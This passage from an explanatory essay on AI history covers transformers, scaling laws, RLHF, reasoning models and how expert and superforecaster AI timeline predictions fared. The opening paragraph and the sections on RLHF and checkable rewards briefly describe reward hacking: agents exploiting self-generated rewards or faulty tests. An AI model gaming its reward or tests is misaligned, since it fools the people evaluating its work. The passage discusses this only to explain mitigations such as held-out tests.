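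Intrinsic drive does not avoid reward hacking, because a reward the system generates for itself is also a measure it can exploit. Schmidhuber's first curious agent, for example, could keep earning its reward from something random without learning anything.

Vaid recommends accepting a program only after it passes tests the agent has not seen. Like Lenat's protected code, this keeps part of the evaluation out of the learner's reach. It is feasible for programs because someone can write the tests in advance. An assistant learning an office job over six months would often have only the approval of the people it works for to learn from, and they may not notice a shortcut until much later.

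## Attention, scaling laws and human feedback, 2014 to 2022

The language models that led many people to expect human-level AI sooner rest on three advances: attention, scaling laws and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). None began as an attempt to build human-level AI, or to give networks continual learning, intrinsic drive or architectural growth. The transformer paper, which made attention the core of a network, was about translation. The paper that brought human feedback to deep reinforcement learning came out on the same day, 12 June 2017, and was about Atari games and simulated robots.

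### Attention in translation

In 2014, a network for translating sentences had two halves. An encoder read the source sentence one word at a time and updated a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each word. A decoder then wrote the translation from the final state alone. Researchers call networks that carry a state along a sequence like this recurrent. The state was the same length for a five-word sentence as for a fifty-word one. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this fixed length was why translations got much worse as sentences got longer.

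Their network kept the encoder's state at every word. Before writing each word of the translation, the decoder used an operation called attention: it scored every source word for relevance, converted the scores into weights that add up to 1, and used them to average the stored states. A small network computed the scores and was trained with the rest of the model, so nobody had to label which French word matched which English one. French reverses the order of "European Economic Area", so the decoder gave the most weight first to "Area", then to "Economic", then to "European".

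One test sentence was about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The network with attention translated it correctly, while the one without went wrong halfway through and ended with a French phrase about the doctor's state of health. BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human one. Attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. A conventional system that pieced translations together from stored phrases still scored 33.3. The new network scored slightly higher than that system (36.2 to 35.6) only on sentences made up entirely of words in its vocabulary.

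### How the transformer works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent part. In their network, the transformer, words exchange information only through attention:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Each word starts as a list of numbers. The network multiplies that list by three sets of trained weights to make three new lists, called the word's query, key and value. It compares one word's query with every word's key to set how much each word counts, then mixes the values in those proportions. *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables with one row per word, and *d* is the number of entries in a key.

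For example, in the phrase "the river bank", each key could have four entries, so that √*d* is 2, and the query for "bank" could be (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 9% | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 67% | (8, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 24% | (4, 4) |

To get a score, the network multiplies the matching entries of query and key and adds the products. For "river" this is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 4. Softmax then raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each scaled score and divides by the total. The three results are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, so "river" gets 7.39 / 11.11, or 67%. In this example, the first entry of a value stands for water and the second for money, though entries in a real network rarely have such clear meanings. On its own, "bank" has the value (4, 4), balanced evenly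 between the two. After attention its value is (6.3, 1.0), much closer to a riverbank than a financial bank.

The formula divides by √*d* because longer keys produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would give one word almost the entire share and make the slopes too small to learn from. Their standard network ran eight attention operations side by side in each layer, because using only one lowered the BLEU score by 0.9. The formula ignores word order, so the network also adds a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position.

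The main advantage was that much of the training could be done in parallel. A recurrent network has to calculate its states in order, so a text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 successive steps. A transformer layer gets all the scores from one large multiplication, *QK*ᵀ, and graphics chips can do the parts of that multiplication at the same time. In the half of the network that writes, a mask sets the score of every later word to minus infinity, which makes that word's share of the attention zero. The network can therefore be trained to predict every word of a passage at once, using only the words before each one. It still has to produce new text one word at a time. The drawback is that the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, from nine for three words to a million for 1,000.

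The larger of two transformers scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, compared with 26.4 for the best earlier system, which combined several networks. On English-to-French translation, it scored 41.8 after training for three and a half days on eight chips. The best earlier combination of networks scored 41.3 and used about 50 times as much computation. The smaller transformer trained in 12 hours and still beat every earlier English-to-German result, using about 4% as much computation as the previous best system.

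Vaswani and colleagues planned to try attention on images, audio and video, and to make text generation less sequential. They did not predict that one network would handle most tasks involving language. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017), a survey first posted two months later, covers the transformer in one subsection among many on other designs, even though it was revised into 2018. In June 2018, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained the first GPT, a transformer that learned to predict the next word in thousands of books, and then adapted it to a range of language tests. The transformer is still the standard design in 2026. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten, described the current recipe as a transformer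 plus reinforcement learning.

### Could the transformer have come in 2015?

Sholto Douglas thinks that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. His blog post making the case is unfinished, but Patel (2026) summarizes some of it in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Before 2017, many researchers had already recognized that attention could make training more parallel and carry information across longer sequences. Patel uses this example to argue that AI research is full of discoveries that a persistent enough AI system could make by combining known ideas.

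The dates of the transformer's parts support a somewhat weaker claim. Attention was public by September 2014. The training method Adam and dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, were public by the end of that year. But the transformer also needed residual connections, published in December 2015, which add a layer's input to its output so that deep networks train well, and layer normalization, published in July 2016, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. An inventor in June 2015 would have had to find substitutes for both. By the summer of 2016 all the main parts were available, and one group had already used attention without a recurrent network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Other groups were trying to avoid step-by-step processing by using networks that take in a few neighbouring words at a time.

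Hardware probably didn't prevent the transformer from being developed earlier. Vaswani and colleagues used P100 chips, which they rated at 9.5 trillion operations a second. They rated the K40, on sale since 2013, at 3.7 trillion. At those speeds, eight K40s would have trained the smaller transformer in about 31 hours and the larger one in nine days. For comparison, Bahdanau and colleagues had trained each of their networks for about five days.

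Hindsight makes the transformer look easier to invent than it was. *You Could've Invented Transformers* proposes a tutorial that rebuilds the design step by step from very simple language models. Someone who already knows the design can lay out those steps, but a researcher in 2015 would have had many other plausible directions to choose from. On this evidence, a delay of about a year is likely and two years is possible.

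An earlier transformer would also have been less impressive. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks of the time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The paper estimates that the gap was about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017. The computing budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, so a transformer in 2015 would have had roughly a seventeenth as much computation as one in 2017. It would have translated better than the LSTMs of the time, but it would not have matched GPT-3.

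The episode shows that an important idea can arrive a year or more late without any sign of the delay in the trends forecasters extrapolate. Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight applies here, since forecasters in 2015 could easily project chip speeds but not the arrival of the transformer.

### Scaling laws

Transformers can use a great deal of computation, but developers still have to decide how much to buy. In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs extrapolated the results of small training runs to decide which classifiers to use in larger ones. Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu did this on a much larger scale in 2017. In translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, they found that error fell as a power of the amount of training data. This relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.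 Better designs moved the line down but did not seem to make it steeper. However, Gundlach and colleagues later found that the line is steeper for transformers than for LSTMs.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published similar laws for transformer language models. The loss of a language model is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. With enough data, they found that the loss depended on the number of weights, *N*, as

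*L* = (*N*₀ / *N*)^0.076

where *N*₀ is a constant. Ten times as many weights therefore multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, which is 0.84, a cut of about 16%. If the loss starts at 2.0, it falls to 1.68, and the typical probability of the right next piece rises from 13.5% to 18.7%. The next tenfold increase cuts the loss by another 16%. To halve it, a developer would need about 9,000 times as many weights.

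The gains were small relative to the resources added, but very dependable. The relationship held from models with fewer than a thousand weights to one with 1.5 billion, not counting the weights that encode the vocabulary. The group advised developers with ten times as much computing power to make their models 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many as GPT-2.

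That advice was wrong. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who had trained more than 400 models, reported that weights and text should grow in equal proportion. Their formula, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, later built on, is

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *D* is the number of pieces of text used in training, and *E* is the loss that would remain for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* at 1.69, *A* at 406.4, *B* at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. To test the formula, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and nearly five times the text.

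| Model | Weights | Pieces of text | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher had so many weights that adding more could hardly help, and it was trained on too little text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

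Gundlach and colleagues list the causes that later researchers found for the original mistake: Kaplan's group relied on small models, left out the vocabulary weights, and used the same warm-up period (the gradual start of training) for models of every size. The mistake took two years to correct, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests this was partly because it did little harm until training runs became huge. Ho and colleagues put the compute saving from the correction at two to four times for the largest models, which is modest compared with the gain from the transformer.

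Developers no longer follow the Chinchilla proportions. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models may train on up to 100 times as much text as those proportions imply, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. The loss curves can also bend. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's published loss figures have fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

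### A smooth curve and sudden abilities

A forecaster in 2020 could have used the scaling laws to predict the loss of a model ten times larger than GPT-3, but not its abilities. By Kaplan's formula, the full version of GPT-3 should have had a loss only about 18% lower than the version with 13 billion weights, but it was much better at arithmetic. Given a few worked examples, the smaller version got two-digit sums right about half the time and three-digit sums less than 10% of the time. The full version got all the two-digit sums right and 80% of the three-digit ones.

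The loss is an average over all the text, and very little of that text is arithmetic, so a model can go from failing at addition to mastering it while the average hardly moves. Most of an 18% improvement might come from better guesses about names, punctuation and style, and the formula does not separate these from arithmetic.

Many tests also give no credit for a partly right answer. If a problem takes ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford showed that many apparently sudden abilities look gradual if the test gives partial credit. This helps forecasters who have been measuring the separate steps, but it is less help in predicting when a model will be useful for a job nobody has yet broken into steps.

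OpenAI made some progress on this problem. In 2023 it reported that it had predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation, and GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with no more than a thousandth. It added that some abilities remained hard to predict. Loss after initial training also doesn't reflect what a model learns in later stages. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after initial training, but capability scores of 127 and 149.

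A few people saw early how much scale would matter. In 2018 OpenAI published an analysis showing that the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months, and recommended preparing for much more capable systems. Rich Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that methods which exploit more computation eventually beat those that build in human knowledge. He was writing about search and learning in general and made no forecast about language models. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued from GPT-3 that simply making language models larger might go most of the way to general intelligence, and that most laboratories had failed to take the idea seriously. Dwarkesh Patel later introduced him as one of the first people to see the scaling of language models coming.

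Most specialists doubted that scaling would be enough, and even OpenAI had reservations. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, warned that training models to predict text might already be reaching its limits. That July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that there was far too much hype about the model. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. The respondents had guessed that nearly half of their colleagues would agree.

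### Human feedback

GPT-3 continued text, so it did not always do what someone asked. When told to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might add a list of similar instructions, because such lists appear on the web. No formula measures how helpful an answer is, so developers could not simply write down a better reward.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had worked on the same difficulty with simulated robots. In their 2017 paper, they wanted a one-legged robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize and awkward to define. A person watched pairs of clips a second or two long and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A reward model learned to give each clip a score that matched these choices. It treated the probability that a person would prefer clip A to clip B as

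*P*(A over B) = *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

where *r* is a clip's total score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73%. When the person chose B instead, training lowered the score of A and raised that of B. Meanwhile the robot practised, using the reward model's scores as its reward, and sent new clips for comparison.

The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. A reward that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less graceful flip. Learning from comparisons took little human time because the reward model could score the robot's attempts far more often than any person could watch them.

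Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019. To limit reward hacking, they subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

total = *r* − β ln(*p*_new / *p*_old)

Here *p*_old and *p*_new are the probabilities that the original and retrained models give to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.5, and the original model gives an answer 1% of the time while the retrained model gives it 8% of the time. The penalty is then 0.5 × ln 8, or 1.04 points, each time the retrained model gives that answer. The reward model has to score the answer at least that much higher to justify the change.

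In March 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, which combined these steps. They first trained GPT-3 on good answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each request, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. They used reinforcement learning to raise the model's scores, while the penalty limited its drift. On requests like those from OpenAI's customers, people preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which was 135 times larger. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers.

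The comparison tested whether people liked the answers. The small model did not know more than GPT-3, which often had the knowledge for a good answer but did not produce one. Retraining the full-sized model took less than 2% of the computation used for GPT-3's original training, too little to teach it much about the world. It also made the model worse at some standard language tests, a mild case of forgetting. The researchers reduced this loss by mixing in some text like that used in the original training, a form of rehearsal.

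Some of the method's developers had predicted that it would matter for language. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that learning rewards for language was a key to making reinforcement learning practical and safe in the real world, but they did not foresee a mass market. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a descendant of InstructGPT, as a research preview in November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT's techniques were not particularly innovative. He was right, since the techniques were years old by then, but their lack of novelty did not indicate how much effect the product would have. Developers still use human preferences in 2026, though reinforcement learning now relies heavily on another source of reward.

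### Training on answers that a program can check

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of what companies call reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. During training, such a model attempts many problems whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks with a set of tests. A program checks the attempts and rewards those that succeed, and training makes the model more likely to produce the working that led to them. This method doesn't need a reward model to predict what a person would prefer, but a model can still exploit a faulty test, as Vaid's agents did.

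GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on a 15-question qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that developers first tried reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and that the models then proved useful in many other fields, much as the transformer had spread beyond translation.

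Reasoning models sped up overall progress considerably. Since the first ones appeared, the best score on a capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Few observers noticed the change at the time. Two months after the release of o1, news reports described a slowdown in AI because gains from larger training runs had disappointed some developers.

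However, in another analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on the index nearly doubled in pace from about April 2024, five months before o1 was available. In a third, Epoch AI fitted competing curves to four measures of progress, found strong evidence of acceleration in three, and attributed it to reasoning models. The new kind of training probably explains most of the acceleration, but companies were also spending more on computing and improving their data at the same time.

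### New ideas and added computing power

Computing power grew enormously in the same years as these advances, though people who say the advances compressed timelines usually mean the ideas. Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two, using results from about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months). Even so, growth in computation contributed more to the improvement than better methods did.

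Gundlach and colleagues summarize those estimates as a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency and a roughly ten-million-fold increase in computation. If a tenfold gain in either counts equally, better methods account for about 38% of the progress. A later correction that they cite would make the efficiency gain about ten times smaller and lower the share to around 32%.

This division treats the two causes as independent, but their own experiments suggest that each depended on the other. The experiments measured the value of each innovation by how many times as much computation a network would need without it. In small training runs, all the improvements since 2012 that they could account for came to less than 100-fold. At the scale of 2023 they came to 3,360-fold. The change from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, together 88% of the total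 on a logarithmic scale. The figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation, since the largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, but the same pattern was clear within the experiments. The transformer and the extra computation would each have added much less ability without the other.

Better training text also mattered. Patel and Han trained models with each year's published methods and text from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their models were also small, and they caution that new model designs may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure.

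Ideas like this are hard to recognize in advance. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations bring little or no benefit in small training runs, and some do harm, but they help more as the runs get larger. A researcher who tests such an idea only in a small run may reasonably drop it. The same could be true of some existing method for continual learning or growing networks, although there is no evidence so far that points to a particular one.

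The transformer and the computing power it could use made new abilities arrive sooner, while RLHF made existing abilities easier to use and let millions of people see them. Experts' forecasts moved mostly after these abilities became widely visible. In large surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, although the transformer, the scaling laws and GPT-3 were all public by then. It moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

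## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments scored against events, 2016 to 2026

The 13-year change came from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace and AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. They asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines would reach various milestones, many of them decades away. From 2021, other groups ran contests and panels with questions about the next year or two, and many of those questions now have known answers.

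### Four surveys of AI researchers

The main question in the surveys was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to consider when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted the machines, and to assume no major disruption to science.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
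| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

The December 2024 survey drew 1,580 replies. AI Impacts published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that the expected wait for human-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022. Six years had passed between the surveys, so the expected date moved only two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a separate 2019 survey of 296 researchers, gives a similar date of 2060.

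Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, examined the jump to 2047. They had invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but found that this had no notable effect on opinion. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the average date moved only one year earlier, and 11 dates moved later. Respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had little room to move earlier. Even so, respondents seem to have revised their general outlook more than their estimates for particular abilities.

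Some of those estimates were already out of date. In 2022 the respondents expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027. In 2023 they changed this to 2025, although models could arguably already do it.

Most people who received AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) did not answer it. The group wrote to 20,066 researchers, 18,459 of whom had working addresses, and offered $50. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views on AI's risks. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to reply. Those among them who replied expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a complete sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

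### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asked a different group of respondents when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 they gave an even chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the date given for every task. In 2022 the gap was more than a century.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, calls the survey "full of contradictions" for this reason. Grace and her colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Complete automation may have seemed further away to people answering about occupations because they had first thought about actual jobs, giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers and then naming a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Some people may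 also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

Estimates also depend on the form of the question. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the first group's median wait for a 50% chance of machines doing every task was 20 years. The second group's median chance was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate dates, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

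These differences are larger than the 13-year change in 2023. But AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical between surveys, so the change is good evidence that opinion moved, even though the date depends heavily on the question.

### Turning the answers into one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averages the curves. A gamma curve can pass through any two of the points but usually not all three, so when one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Tom Adamczewski tried curves that match all three points and found that the combined result barely changed.

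Averaging the curves matters more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The median is 5%, but the two highest estimates raise the mean to about 32%, far above what most of the group believes. For later years, a few people who think human-level AI may never arrive hold the mean down. Adamczewski used the median instead, and combined the answers about tasks and occupations.

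| Answers and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His figure of 2110 for occupations is six years earlier than the published one. He is not confident that the median is the better choice, but he is much more confident that reports should show how much researchers disagree. For 2048, a quarter of the researchers put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

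Readers who see a date usually see only the earlier one, for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations, and 13 gave neither.

### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best AI scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The combined forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. Google's model Minerva nearly reached it three years early, scoring 50.3% at the end of June 2022. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, but overestimated it on a test of whether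 image classifiers can resist deliberately misleading pictures.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people about threats to humanity and about shorter-term developments. Some were experts in the subjects and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. The organizers scored the first 38 of its 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament. These are the probabilities the two groups gave to what actually happened in AI:

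| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' median date for Olympiad gold was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. Scored as single yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gets 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

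The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers its first results, from 339 experts. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. According to Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, 23% of the experts thought AI would solve the benchmark by 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

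Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and later scored his own answers. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, higher than most panelists expected, but AI reached 40% a year before that date. Part of his mistake was thinking about progress in percentage points. He writes that going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20% on the curve that scores usually follow. A forecaster who sees a rise of two points and expects two more will therefore guess far too low.

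Two other LEAP forecasts looked too low within weeks. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December. That score represents only five of the 15 problems, and earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, so the improvement was smaller than the percentages suggest.

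The second concerned the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. The research group METR measures it on software tasks. When LEAP opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. The rise from 1.5 hours was already 84% of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year.

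These experts still placed human-level AI far away. In the same survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median date for AGI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The definition covered only non-physical work. Both dates are also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches about 60% by 2065, so the date at which they would give AGI an even chance falls between those years.

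LEAP's panel predicted what share of its members would later choose each of several scenarios as closest to events, but the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented these predictions in LEAP's report as the scenarios' probabilities. A forecaster can be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the fastest scenario without giving that scenario a 23% chance. After a critic pointed out the error, the institute corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*.

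### A group that did well on benchmarks

Volunteers recruited through the AI Digest website had a better record. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Many were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best results at the end of 2025.

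| Benchmark | At the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath, so later respondents could use that result in their forecasts. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

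The volunteers were less accurate about effects outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI's analysis suggests that a current one would have raised their forecast only to about $19 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which it did. But they overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when about 0.6% did.

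### The mathematics forecasts

The largest errors were about mathematics. In 2023 the AI researchers in Grace's survey gave an even chance that AI would prove theorems fit for a top journal within 22 years. They gave 27 years for solving long-standing problems such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median estimate for a problem of this standing was about 2054, some 30 years away and slightly later than in 2023, if the two figures are comparable. In September 2026, 21 months after that estimate, OpenAI published its AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof.

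By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known solutions, as in FrontierMath, and finding something new. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

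LEAP's experts did somewhat better. They gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Panelists with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored his statement or put little trust in company announcements. Such scepticism was reasonable in general, but he was nearly right about the date, although a different company published the solution.

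Simon and Newell had made the opposite mistake in 1957, when they predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. The size of their error depends on which result counts as the first such theorem.

| Forecast | What counts | Predicted | Happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | A computer helps to prove an important theorem | 1967 | 1976 | 9 years too early |
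| Simon and Newell | A computer proves the Robbins conjecture | 1967 | 1996 | 29 years too early |
| Simon and Newell | AI solves a Millennium problem | 1967 | 2026 | 59 years too early |
| 2024 survey | AI solves a problem of Millennium standing | 2054 | 2026 | 28 years too late |

The first row uses the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases. Simon and Newell wrote that a computer would "discover and prove" an important theorem, so counting this proof is too generous to them. But substantial help was enough under LEAP's question, and by that standard Simon and Newell were wrong by only nine years. They did not say what made a theorem important, so the second and third rows are both defensible.

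The 2024 question has a clearer standard, but its wording also affects the result. Like the 2016 question about Atari games, it asked when the work would be feasible, not when someone would do it. The solution may have been feasible before September 2026, which would make the error slightly larger. If the question had asked when the prize would be awarded, it would still be open, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication. Under any of these wordings, the median researcher's estimate was off by more than two decades.

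### Forecasts that were too fast or about right

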